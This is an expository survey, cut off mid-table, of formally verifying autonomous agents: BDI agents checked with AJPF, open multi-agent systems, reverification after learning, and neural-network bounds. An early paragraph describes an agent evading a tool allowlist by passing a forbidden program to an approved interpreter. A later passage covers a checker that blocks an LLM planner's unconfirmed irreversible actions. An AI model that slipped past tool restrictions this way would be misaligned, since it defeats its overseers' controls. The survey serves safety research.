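A restriction on what an agent may run has to cover its tools as well. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) studies language models that ask a computer to run programs for them. A list of approved tools gives little protection if it includes an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives. The agent can pass a forbidden program to the interpreter as data while using only approved tools.

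### Agents that join and leave

Most model checkers require the number of agents to be specified in advance. Some methods cover any number of agents, as long as that number stays the same throughout the run. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) studies systems in which agents may join or leave at any moment, as robots in an office building might.

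In their model, every agent is a copy of the same simple program, and both the agents and their environment have finitely many states. Verification is still undecidable, because an unlimited supply of agents can serve as unlimited memory. A controller can store the number seven by keeping seven agents in a particular state, and add one by putting another agent into that state, waiting for a newcomer if necessary. If one of these agents leaves, the stored number drops by one. The system therefore imitates a "lossy counter machine", a simple computer whose counters can lose value at any time. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it always stops regardless of its starting state, so none can decide this for the agents either.

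Kouvaros and colleagues found a class of systems that an algorithm can verify. In these "collective" systems, an agent responds to which actions the agents perform but not to how many agents perform them. If two robots turn and one waits, each reacts only to the fact that at least one robot turned and at least one waited.

They gave each agent two extra states, "not yet joined" and "left", which turn arrivals and departures into ordinary actions. A run with 12 agents in total then corresponds to a run of a closed system with 12 agents, and an algorithm for closed systems of every size already existed. The method assumes that each run involves finitely many agents, but sets no upper limit. Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio had earlier shown how to verify open systems under other conditions in *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, but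 had not built a tool.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested their tool on robots that move along a four-position track and have sensors that can be wrong by one position. Each robot must stop at position 2 or 3 and never enter position 4. The tool confirmed that the robots meet this requirement, however many there are. Building the model, which had 1.49 million reachable states, took 30 seconds and 199 megabytes of memory.

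Many systems are not collective, for instance because only one agent at a time may use a shared resource. For some of these, Kouvaros and colleagues use a cutoff, which is a number of agents large enough to show every behaviour relevant to the specification. If the cutoff is three, a result checked for systems with up to three agents also holds for three thousand. Newcomers could invalidate the result, so the method requires them to wait until the next step that all the agents take together, such as the start of a new phase. Some non-collective systems have no cutoff, and verification remains undecidable for the class as a whole, so the tool sometimes gives no answer.

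Their example for the wider class is a tunnel with room for one train and a light that controls entry. The model had only 45 reachable states. The tool confirmed, for any number of trains, that two trains are never in the tunnel together. It also found that a red light may never turn green again, because a train can leave the system while it is inside the tunnel. The same fault could affect robots that share a lift. If one loses its network connection inside, the controller may keep the others out forever.

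These methods allow for an unknown number of agents, but the kinds of agent must be known in advance. Kouvaros and colleagues say that their results extend to a finite number of different programs, but this still doesn't cover a visitor's robot that nobody in the building has seen before.

### How quickly the states multiply

When the agents are known and their number is fixed, a model checker can in principle search every combination of their states. Gordon's three planetary machines have two, two and three states, which makes 12 joint states. Ten agents with ten states each have 10¹⁰ joint states. A checker that examines a million states per second would need just under three hours to search them all, and about 32 years for 15 such agents.

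The checker can often avoid examining every joint state separately. If the ten agents are identical and the requirement treats them alike, it only has to record how many agents are in each state, which reduces ten billion joint states to 92,378. Gordon cites a system with 10¹²⁰ states that researchers had checked by 1994 using reduction techniques. However, many of those techniques suited only certain systems, and few were fully automatic.

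Verifying each agent separately would avoid the multiplication, but Franco and Gershenson note that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe as a group. For example, one robot parked in either half of a fire exit leaves room to pass, but two robots, one in each half, block it.

Even a single agent can have too many states to search. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent that remembers only its last L results, each of which is a whole number from 0 to B, and whose tools all have time limits. Whether it ever runs a forbidden program is then decidable (given a way to recognise such programs), because the agent must eventually stop or repeat itself. But a verifier that can only observe the agent's responses may need

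(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

observations. With ten possible values and a memory of 20 results, that is more than 10²⁰, or about 3,000 years' work at a billion observations per second. Reading the agent's code doesn't help in the worst case either. Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time. Most experts doubt that such problems have fast solutions.

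### Would it help to build only machines that halt?

Programs that might run forever cause much of this trouble, so designers could try to avoid them. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) represents human values by a "judge", a function that takes an AI system's input and output and returns "true" or "false". By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether the judge would return "true" for all its outputs. But an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input is L bits long, a verifier can try all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each result. Melo and colleagues therefore propose that every AI system should be guaranteed to halt, for example by a counter that forces it into a final state.

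They are right about the network, but the argument depends on the fixed input length as well as on halting. Suppose a program receives a message of n characters, runs some other program P for n steps, and does harm only if P has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it is harmless for messages of every length exactly when P never stops, so no algorithm can decide for all such programs whether they are harmless. Franco and Gershenson similarly find that an agent's safety is decidable when its tools' running time, the size of its values and the length of its memory are all limited, but undecidable if any one of these limits is removed.

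Melo and colleagues acknowledge that repetition can undo the guarantee. A language model may stop after a fixed number of words, but an agent can call it again and again. The inspection robot is also supposed to work for years. Its owner could divide the work into finite shifts, with rules for what is passed from one to the next. But if the robot keeps what it learned, a verifier still has to consider the whole series of shifts, which may have no fixed end.

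Verification can also take too long. A black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 bits, so there are more than 10³⁰⁸ possible images. Melo and colleagues accept that checking every input is impractical, and mention that a verifier can check whole regions of similar inputs at once. They suggest keeping systems within about 2⁸⁰ steps, which would still take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

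Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for T steps, any checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on some short program. That program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that answers early is wrong. Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight checkers and tried eight time limits. The only checker that was always right simulated the program for the whole limit. One that simulated it for half the limit was wrong every time.

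Another proposal from Melo and colleagues is to subtract a growing time cost from the agent's reward:

U = R − αe^(βt)

If the reward R is never more than 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per minute, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after about 46 minutes. But this only stops an agent that maximises U, and Melo and colleagues began by asking whether an AI system pursues the goal its designers specified. A counter that the agent cannot change is more reliable.

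Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding alternative to verifying the network, which is to apply the judge to each output and replace any output it rejects with a default that it approves. This works for any network, provided that the judge approves at least one output for every input. The inspection robot's original rules don't meet that condition, since no action satisfied them all when there was both an obstacle and an alarm. A judge that checks one output at a time also can't determine whether the robot will eventually reach room 4. They take the judge as given, so somebody still has to write the specification.

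Their broader and more useful advice is to build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished system. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen reach much the same conclusion. A computer can check every row of even a 20-condition rule table in seconds. The engineer can therefore make far more of the robot's behaviour checkable by separating its decision rules from its camera than by making the whole machine halt.

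## Can an agent's decisions be verified without modelling the world?

If an engineer separates a robot's decision rules from its camera and motors, a model checker can check the rules on their own. The result covers what the robot decides, given what its sensors report, but not what happens around it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that this is the right thing to prove about a system's decision-making component. Because nobody can model the real world exactly, they aim to prove that an agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, whatever information it receives.

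They compare this with how regulators treat people. A safety case for an aircraft usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe, and doesn't examine the pilot's decisions any further. If a program replaces the pilot, engineers can examine the program much more closely.

The method relies on dividing the system into three layers. Engineers test the hardware in real surroundings, and they analyse control software, such as an autopilot, with mathematics and simulation. They formally verify only the decision-maker on top, which rarely needs exact sensor values. The inspection robot's control software may track the battery voltage to two decimal places, but the decision-maker only needs a yes-or-no input for whether the battery is low. The decision-maker therefore often has few enough inputs for a model checker to try every combination.

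### A program with beliefs, goals and plans

The decision-maker in this work is a belief-desire-intention agent. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan, which Rao and Georgeff turned into a logic. An agent's beliefs are the statements it stores about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These are names for data structures. A robot "believes" that a corridor is clear if its list of beliefs contains or implies that statement, even if the statement is false.

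Gwendolen is a programming language for such agents. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use it to program a robot that searches a collapsed building for a survivor. They represent the building as a grid of nine squares. The robot's goal is to reach a state in which it can leave, and two of its plans are:

`+!leave : { B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y) } ← +found`

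`+!leave : { B area_empty } ← +leave`

Each plan has a trigger before the colon, a condition in braces and a list of steps after the arrow. The trigger here is the goal "leave", B stands for "believes", and a plus sign before a statement adds that statement to the robot's beliefs. If the robot believes it is at some square and a human is there, it records that it has found someone. If it believes the whole area is empty, it records that it can leave.

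Other plans move the robot to an unchecked square, where it reads its sensor. If the sensor detects nobody, the robot marks the square as empty and moves to another. Once it believes that every square is empty, a rule lets it conclude that the area is empty. If it finds someone, it sends the position to a second robot, which lifts rubble.

### Checking the program with AJPF

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a model checker that runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model of it. Gwendolen programs run on Java, and AJPF runs them on a special Java virtual machine that can save a state, follow one continuation, and then return to the saved state to try another.

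One property that Dennis and colleagues checked was

□ (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

In words, whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. The check works as follows:

1. The engineer writes a small substitute for the world. Each time the robot asks for sensor readings, the substitute chooses at random between "human here" and "no human here".
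2. AJPF runs the program. At every random choice it splits the run in two and follows both branches.
3. In each state, AJPF looks up which of the three statements in the property follow from the robot's stored beliefs.
4. If the robot believes it can leave but believes neither of the other two statements, AJPF reports the run that led there. Otherwise it continues until it has explored every branch.

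If the robot read its sensor once per square and always took the same route, there would be ten runs to check, one for each square where it could detect something and one where it detects nothing. AJPF confirmed the property.

This result does not establish that the robot finds the survivor, because a robot with a dead sensor would search all nine squares, conclude that the area was empty and leave, without violating the property. To prove that the robot finds the survivor, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square, its beliefs about its own position are correct, and the survivor stays still. AJPF had already verified that a robot that never believes it sees a human eventually believes it has visited every square. An automatic prover used this result and the assumptions to prove that the robot eventually finds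 the survivor. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the survivor could crawl into a square that the robot has already searched.

They could not prove that the second robot would ever believe the survivor was free, because the rubble might never clear. They proved instead that once the robot believes it knows where the survivor is, it eventually either intends to free the survivor or believes the survivor is already free.

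### Satellites

The second case study used software that was not written with verification in mind. It controls satellites that fly in formation in low orbit, where each one is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. A separate program turns measurements such as fuel pressure into statements such as "thruster x is broken". Dennis and colleagues read that program to list the statements that might reach the decision-maker.

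The table gives some of their results. Each one is about what the satellites believe, and "succeeds" means that the satellite comes to believe the step has worked.

| Result | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite takes and keeps its place, if planning and flying succeed and no thruster breaks | 33 | 10 s |
| A satellite keeps its place or registers a broken thruster, if planning succeeds and any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
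| A satellite keeps its place, if planning and flying succeed and it can always repair the one thruster that can break | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A leader gets four satellites into a line, if all respond | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader never gives one satellite two places | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| The leader changes the formation from a square to a line, if all respond | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

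The checks found faults that earlier simulations and hardware tests had missed. In one, a satellite had no plan for learning of another broken thruster after it had already given up a manoeuvre. Fisher and colleagues describe another, in which a satellite that received new orders while recovering from a fuel leak could try to fly to two places at once.

The formulas still need validation. Dennis and colleagues print a formula for the rule that a satellite cannot be in two places at once. Read literally, it rules out a satellite being on the left, in the middle and on the right all at once, but would allow one to be on the left and in the middle.

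AJPF is slow because it executes the real program at every step. The largest check covered about 3.5 states per second on a laptop, while Kouvaros and colleagues' tool covered about 50,000. Dennis and colleagues therefore had to restrict the inputs, such as by letting only one of the three thrusters break in the check where the satellite can always repair its thruster. The method also assumes a fixed program, although *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) set out to extend Gwendolen to agents that revise their descriptions of their own actions.

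### Adaptive cruise control

The third case study builds on a proof by Loos and co-authors, who used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars never collide if each follows a simple rule. While the gap to the car in front is safe, a car may choose any acceleration within its limits. Otherwise it must brake, or stay still if it has already stopped. The safe gap depends on much the same quantities as Mobileye's formula.

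Dennis and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent whose goal is to drive at the speed limit. A second version also changes lanes, keeping left and overtaking on the right as the UK Highway Code requires. They wanted to know whether these extra aims could make the agent break the safety rule. AJPF tried every combination of inputs, including a driver who brakes and accelerates at once, which a faulty sensor might report. It confirmed that

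□ (A accelerate → B safe)

where A means that the agent's last action was the one named. The second version changes lane only if it believes that the move is safe. They give no state counts or running times for this case or for the search robot.

The property about acceleration covers only part of Loos's rule. A car that held its speed while the gap closed would satisfy the property, even though the rule requires it to brake. The agent has a plan for braking when the gap becomes unsafe, so it may well follow the whole rule, but this property doesn't prove it.

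Webster's team used the same approach for its three passages from the Rules of the Air.

### Robots in nuclear stores

Much of the recent work concerns places too dangerous for people. Farrell and colleagues note that the nuclear industry makes little use of AI because the safety of AI is hard to demonstrate. They describe an inspection robot with a separate safety system that can overrule the main controller.

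Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a prototype of this robot. Ordinary navigation software drives it, while a Gwendolen agent watches for obstacles within 5 centimetres. The agent has a single plan:

`+too_close : { True } ← stop_moving, +stopped`

AJPF verified that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The result is weak because the plan adds the belief "stopped" straight after sending the command, whether or not the wheels have responded. "Eventually" also sets no deadline. A robot travelling at half a metre per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, so it could satisfy the property and still hit the obstacle.

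Benjumea and colleagues therefore added other evidence. They modelled the component that passes speed commands to the motors and proved that it replaces every command with zero while a stop request is active. In laboratory tests, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. They acknowledge that the robot may stop beside a hazard.

### When the belief is false

The main objection to the method is that a correct decision based on a false belief can still kill someone. If the cruise-control agent's sensor is stuck on "safe", the agent will accelerate into the car in front without violating its verified property.

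Fisher and colleagues accept this, but reply that engineers should ask separately whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. Their method answers only the first question. Separating the two helps engineers decide after an accident whether to repair the plans or the sensors. It gives less assurance to people near the robot, whose safety also depends on the accuracy of its beliefs. The method could even favour a robot that detects less, since one that cannot detect glass doors will never believe that one is in its way, and so cannot fail a requirement to stop when it believes this.

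The property "never do what you believe is unsafe" lets an agent act when it has no belief either way, while "act only if you believe it is safe" does not. The cruise-control property has the second, stricter form.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules for a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo on the Moon. Some of the rover's actions are irreversible. For example, removing a module from a unit that still has power ruins the connector. Under the looser rule, the rover could take any action unless it knew that one of the action's preconditions was false. It took a hazardous action, meaning an irreversible one with a false precondition, in about 7% of 21,000 trials. Under the stricter rule, it had to confirm every precondition before an irreversible action, and it took no hazardous actions.

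Those trials assumed that the sensors were always right. Huang and colleagues then made some readings wrong:

| Share of wrong readings | Trials with a hazardous action, under the stricter rule |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 0 of 5,000 |
| 5% | 2 of 1,000 |
| 10% | 4 of 1,000 |

The measured error rate on the full simulated rover was 0.72%. The results suggest that false beliefs do not necessarily invalidate the guarantee, since a wrong reading does so only when it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action. But the figures in the table are averages over many missions, and some repairs need no irreversible action, so the risk per irreversible action must be higher than those figures.

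### How far do the separate results add up?

A proof about decisions can support a claim about the whole robot if the other parts have guarantees that fit it. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, a paper they updated in August 2026, give rules for joining such guarantees. Each component has a contract, which states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. If each component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, the contracts form a chain. For the inspection robot, the chain could be:

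- If a person steps in front of the robot, the camera software eventually reports it.
- If the camera software reports a person, the decision-maker eventually orders a stop.
- If the decision-maker orders a stop, the wheels eventually stop.

It follows that if a person steps in front of the robot, the wheels eventually stop. The logic is sound, but the three statements rest on different kinds of evidence. The first relies on tests with a sample of people, while AJPF might prove the second. If the camera software fails 1% of the time and the wheels 0.1%, the whole chain can fail up to 1.1% of the time, even if the second statement is proved.

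The chain also has three "eventually"s, so the robot might stop only after it has hit the person. Each "eventually" would need a deadline, and the longest the robot could take to stop would be the sum of all three.

Luckcuck and colleagues applied their rules to a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a nuclear store. A Gwendolen agent chooses where to go next and abandons the mission if the radiation is too high. To keep the analysis manageable, they let engineers exclude software with a good record from it, such as the navigation package move_base. When Benjumea and colleagues used move_base in simulation, it repeatedly took their robot so close to obstacles that the safety agent had to intervene, even after they had adjusted the package's settings. A component's good record is therefore weak evidence that it will behave as the rest of the verification assumes.

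A shared component can also weaken several links at once. In Benjumea and colleagues' prototype, the navigation software and the safety agent rely on the same laser scanner, so neither can react to an obstacle that the scanner misses. They plan to use separate sensors and computers in the final version.

Farrell and colleagues say it is an open question how to combine results from different techniques, partly because it is hard to be sure that two techniques have verified the same property. The cruise control example comes closest to combining them convincingly, because the decision-maker and the proof about moving cars share a precise definition of "safe". It still requires a proof that the agent brakes when it should, and evidence that the sensors and brakes work.

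### Why the method does not carry over to neural networks

AJPF can check a property with a belief operator because it can look up what a Gwendolen agent believes. A neural network stores numbers, and no agreed rule determines which of them amount to a belief that the gap is safe. The formula □ (A accelerate → B safe) therefore has no definite meaning for a network that drives a car.

A Gwendolen plan cannot start unless its condition holds. A language model that writes out its reasoning has no such guarantee, though it may resemble a Gwendolen agent. It could write "this unit has no power" and then remove the module without that action depending on the sentence.

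The number of possible inputs is also a problem. The simpler cruise-control agent has four yes-or-no inputs, which give 16 combinations at each step. A network that decides directly from a camera image has far too many inputs to try one by one. Other tools can prove that a network's output stays within limits for a whole range of inputs, but Farrell and colleagues list scalability and the narrow range of properties these tools can express as current challenges. Such a proof also couldn't show whether the network's inputs contained the information needed to avoid a mistake.

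Engineers can still combine a network with an explicit decision-maker. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design in which networks handle narrow tasks, such as recognising objects, and a belief-desire-intention agent makes the main decisions. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) suggests filters that determine when a goal proposed by an AI agent becomes an intention.

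Huang and colleagues tested a similar design, in which a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, planned the rover's work while a separate program kept a list of what the rover knew and blocked any irreversible action with an unconfirmed precondition. The program added facts to this list only from the trusted starting information and later measurements, so the model could not get an action approved by asserting that it was safe. In 58 simulated runs, the program blocked all 23 irreversible actions that had unconfirmed preconditions, of which the model proposed 19 during normal work and the researchers inserted four.

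Their proof holds for any planner, even a malicious one, as long as the measurements are correct. But it covers only actions somebody has classed as irreversible and preconditions somebody has written down. If nobody has classed driving over a power cable as irreversible, the rover may do it on an unchecked assumption.

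## Does a proof survive when the agent learns?

A proof covers the version of the agent that somebody checked. If the inspection robot passes verification on Monday and changes one of its rules on Tuesday, the proof still holds for Monday's version, but that version is no longer in use. The new rule may be just as safe, but nobody has shown that it is. Checking a property again after the agent has changed is called reverification.

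A proof that the robot is adaptive in the sense of Smith and colleagues doesn't remove the need for it. Such a proof guarantees that the robot will return to working as intended after a disturbance, but not that it will behave correctly in the meantime.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon studied agents that revise their own plans in the field. In her example, a far rover (F) collects samples on another planet and delivers them to an intermediary rover (I). Rover I carries them to a lander (L), which also transmits data to Earth. Each machine's plan is a finite-state automaton, which is a diagram of states with arrows between them. Each state allows certain actions, and the machine then follows the arrow whose condition matches what it and the others did. The lander's plan is:

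| Lander's state | Lander's action | Next state if I receives | Next state if I delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Transmit | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Transmitting | Pause | Pausing | Transmitting |
| Pausing | Pause | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Receiving | Receive | Transmitting | Receiving |

The machines have to satisfy two properties together:

- P1: □ ¬(I delivers ∧ L transmits)
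- P2: □ (F delivers → ◇ L receives)

P1 requires that no new data arrive while the lander is sending old data. P2 has the same form as the alarm rule. A model checker confirmed both for the joint plan, which combines the states of all three machines.

### Changes that cannot break a property

An agent can change such a plan in four basic ways. It can delete an arrow, narrow an arrow's condition, add an arrow or widen a condition. Gordon proved that deleting and narrowing preserve every temporal property, because the changed plan allows only runs that it allowed before, and all of those satisfied the property. The agent therefore needs no reverification after these changes, however large the plan is. Adding and widening can create new runs, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the property.

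Many useful changes redirect an arrow, which means deleting or narrowing one arrow and adding or widening another. If all the machines follow one joint plan, some redirections are certain to preserve any property of the form "this never happens", because they make no new action reachable. These redirections can still break a response property like P2.

Gordon shows this with an abstract example, adapted here to the inspection robot. Suppose accepting an alarm moves the robot from "waiting" to "travelling", and an inspection always follows. The robot then learns to stay in "waiting" after it accepts an alarm. It has gained no new action, but it can now accept alarms for ever without inspecting anything.

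When each machine has its own plan, redirecting an arrow can break P1 as well. For example, changing "Receiving" to "Transmitting" in the first row of the lander's table makes the lander stay where it is. If F delivers, I receives and L transmits in the same step, rover I moves to its delivering state, where delivering is its only action. The lander would have moved to Receiving at the same moment under the old plan, but under the new one it is still in Transmitting, and if it transmits again, P1 fails. Checking only the lander's plan would miss the problem, because the lander could already transmit.

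### What a deletion leaves behind

These results assume that every plan is complete, meaning that a machine always has a next state whatever the others do. Deleting an arrow can break that assumption, and the repair may be unsafe even if the deletion alone is safe. For example, if the lander loses its arrow from Transmitting to Receiving, it has no next state when it transmits while I receives. Gordon leaves it to the learner to keep plans complete, so the learner has to choose another next state for this case. Choosing Transmitting would repeat the change that broke P1.

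Deleting an action avoids this difficulty, because the plan no longer needs a next state for an action the machine never takes. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the agent can delete "transmit", and the lander can still pause. But suppose its receiver breaks and the agent deletes "receive", the only action in the Receiving state. When Rover F makes a delivery, the lander enters Receiving and has no action to take, so the agent's learning has produced an empty response.

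P2 still holds after this deletion, by the theorem, because a run that reaches a dead end doesn't count as a violation. But the samples never reach the lander. Gordon notes that a learner should check that its new plan allows at least one infinite run, but this is too weak, because the lander could still follow a different run to a dead end. A better check is that every machine has an action in every joint state the machines can reach.

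### Rechecking only what changed

For changes that might add new runs, Gordon wrote programs that recheck only part of the joint plan. Suppose three machines have 45 states each, and their actions can combine in 12 ways. The table for the joint plan then has 45³ × 12 entries, or about 1.1 million. If one machine changes one entry in its own table, the program has to update only the joint states that include the changed state, and only for one combination of actions, which comes to 45² = 2,025 entries.

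The search for violations can also start from those joint states, leaving out any that the machines could not reach before the change. It first follows only the changed action, then continues as usual. This is enough for P1 and P2 because the change does not affect anything that happens before it. In the worst case, though, the search must still visit every joint state.

Widening a condition in a single joint plan needs even less work. For a property like P1, the program only checks whether the newly allowed action is forbidden. For a response property, it rejects any new action that would require a response or could replace a required one. For example, if the robot must inspect a room at some point in its plan, allowing it to wait there instead might let it skip the inspection. This test never approves a harmful change, but it rejects some harmless ones. In the example, the robot might still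 have inspected the room later. After a rejection, the agent can go back to its old plan and try a different change.

### Where the half-billion figure comes from

Gordon reports speedups of up to half a billion times, measured on randomly generated plans, not on the rovers' plans. Each test used three machines, each with 25 or 45 states, and 12 joint actions. She built the plans to satisfy the property at the start, for example by leaving out every action that would require a response. She did six runs for each of five "never" properties and five response properties, so every average covers 30 runs. In each run, the program made one random change, then timed a full check and the incremental checks on the same plans.

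The results for machines with 45 states were:

| Change | Property | Full check | Fastest incremental check | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to one machine's plan | Never | 0.40 s | Under 0.002 s | Over 200 times |
| Any change to one machine's plan | Response | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | 8 times |
| Wider condition in the joint plan | Never | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | About 100,000 times |
| Wider condition in the joint plan | Response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | About 480 million times |

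The half-billion figure comes from the last row, where the full check took 48 minutes, mainly because it looked for every violation. It found an average of 12,553 per run, and each one set off a further search. In the second row, where the changes happened to cause no violations, a full check took less than a second. A check that stopped at the first violation would probably have been much faster in the last row.

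The full check also lists what is wrong, whereas the quick test only flags the change as one to avoid. Half of the quick test's answers on these plans were false alarms. Gordon replies that an agent could run the quick test on a long series of changes in the time one full check takes. That is reasonable as long as one of the changes the agent needs can pass the test.

The figure also grows with the size of the plans, because the quick test takes the same time whatever their size. With 25 states per machine, the same comparison gives a speedup of about 14 million. For the rovers' 12 joint states, a full check would be almost instant, so the agent would have little reason to avoid it. The factors of 8 and 200 are probably a better guide to what an agent gains when its changes are mostly sound.

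The method has other limits. It handles one change at a time, and it doesn't cover deadlines or plans that involve probabilities.

### When an action stops working

An agent often needs to change its plan because one of its actions no longer has the effect it used to have. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, extended the Gwendolen language to deal with this. Their agents keep an explicit description of each action, such as:

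`{at(0)} move(0,1) {-at(0), +at(1)} [4]`

This means the robot must be at waypoint 0 before the move, and afterwards it should be at waypoint 1 and no longer at waypoint 0. The 4 is a failure threshold. The robot logs the outcomes of its recent actions, and once four logged attempts at this move have failed, it stops relying on the description and writes a new one.

The robot chooses the new description by giving more weight to recent failures. Suppose the first two failures left it at waypoint 3 and the next two left it where it started. The failures have weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, so "ends at waypoint 3" scores 3, "nothing changes" scores 7, and the robot adopts "nothing changes". If all four failures had left it at waypoint 3, its new description of `move(0,1)` would be "ends at waypoint 3".

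A planning program then looks for a sequence of actions that achieves what the old action did. In the second case it finds `move(0,1), move(3,1)`, which takes the robot to waypoint 1 via waypoint 3. The robot replaces every occurrence of the old action in its plan with this sequence.

Stringer and colleagues tested this on a simulated route with five waypoints. The first move now ended at the wrong waypoint, and they varied the chance that each possible extra move was available. At 10%, the robot found a patch in 3 of 10 runs. At 50% or more, it found one in 9 or 10 of 10 runs. These tests measured whether a patch existed, not whether it was safe.

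How much of an earlier proof still holds depends on its assumptions. Suppose AJPF had checked the original plans against a substitute world that could return any sensor reading after any move. That proof already covers a move that ends in the wrong place, so a blocked corridor does not invalidate it. The patch does invalidate it, because the patch is new code that AJPF has never run. A proof that the robot reaches waypoint 1, however, relies on the old description, so it fails as soon as the corridor is blocked.

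The position paper *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* suggests that the whole system may not need reverification if a new action achieves some or all of what the old one did, but it leaves open when this would be true. Reaching the same final state does not guarantee a safety property, because the robot can break a rule on the way. If waypoint 3 is outside the meeting rooms, and the tenant has banned the camera there, the patched robot violates the ban every time it goes to waypoint 1. The detour also uses more charge. Stringer and colleagues also point out that a patch may have a side effect that prevents a later action in the plan.

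They consider two ways to verify patches. AJPF could recheck the patched plan during quiet periods, but it is too slow for a robot that needs the patch at once. Alternatively, engineers could verify the plan in advance, allowing each action to be replaced by any sequence of actions up to some length, with any outcome. The proof would then cover every patch within that length. However, five waypoints allow 20 different moves, which make 8,420 sequences of one to three moves. Designers would also have to write fallback plans for many outcomes that would be impossible in practice.

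An inspection robot can often wait at its dock while a slow check finishes. For machines such as drones, where learning from failures is dangerous in itself, *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* recommends a controlled stop instead.

### Bounds through a neural network

When a robot retrains its neural network, the weights change, and the verifier has to work out what outputs the new network can produce. The network has no arrows or action descriptions to inspect, so the verifier usually starts with a range of inputs and calculates the range of values each layer can give.

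Take a very small network that reads the distance x to the nearest obstacle, in metres, and sets the robot's speed v, in metres per second. It has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 3)

v = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The robot therefore stands still at 1 metre from an obstacle, speeds up between 1 and 3 metres, and drives at 1 metre per second beyond that. Suppose the owner wants a proof that the speed stays below 1.2 whenever x is between 2 and 4. The calculation goes:

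1. x − 1 is between 1 and 3, so h₁ is between 1 and 3.
2. x − 3 is between −1 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1.
3. v is at least 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 and at most 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

The upper bound of 1.5 is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines h₁ = 3, which requires x = 4, with h₂ = 0, which requires x ≤ 3. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron like h₂ "unstable" because its input can be either positive or negative. Unstable neurons are the main source of loose bounds.

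The verifier can bound the speed more tightly by splitting the problem at x = 3 and keeping each value as a formula in x. Between 2 and 3 metres, h₂ is zero and v = 0.5(x − 1), which is between 0.5 and 1. Between 3 and 4 metres, both neurons are active and v = 0.5(x − 1) − 0.5(x − 3) = 1. The speed therefore never exceeds 1, and the property holds. However, each unstable neuron can double the number of cases.

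### Closing the control loop

The owner cares more about collisions than about speed, so the verifier has to trace the network's output through the robot's motion and back to the network. If the robot is at distance x from a stationary obstacle and sets its speed v once a second, the next distance is x − v.

If the robot starts between 2 and 4 metres away, its speed is between 0.5 and 1 metres per second. Subtracting the two ranges gives a distance between 1 and 3.5 metres after one second. Repeating the calculation gives a distance between 0 and 3.5 metres after two seconds. The possible collision at 0 metres is a false alarm, because the robot would have to be 1 metre away and driving at full speed, and at that distance it stands still.

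Keeping the link between distance and speed solves the problem. If the current distance x is between 1 and 3 metres, the next distance is 0.5x + 0.5. If x is more than 3 metres, the next distance is x − 1. In both cases the next distance is at least 1 metre. By induction, a robot that starts at least a metre from the obstacle stays at least a metre from it. This proof covers an unlimited number of steps, while the range calculation failed after two.

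### What verifiers can handle now

The best-known early test of these methods, published by Katz and co-authors in 2017, used 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 neurons, and some checks took days or never finished. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found an input that violated it.

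Results on other networks in the competition were more mixed:

| Networks | Questions settled by the best tool |
|---|---|
| Control systems with 2 to 6 inputs | 12 of 12 |
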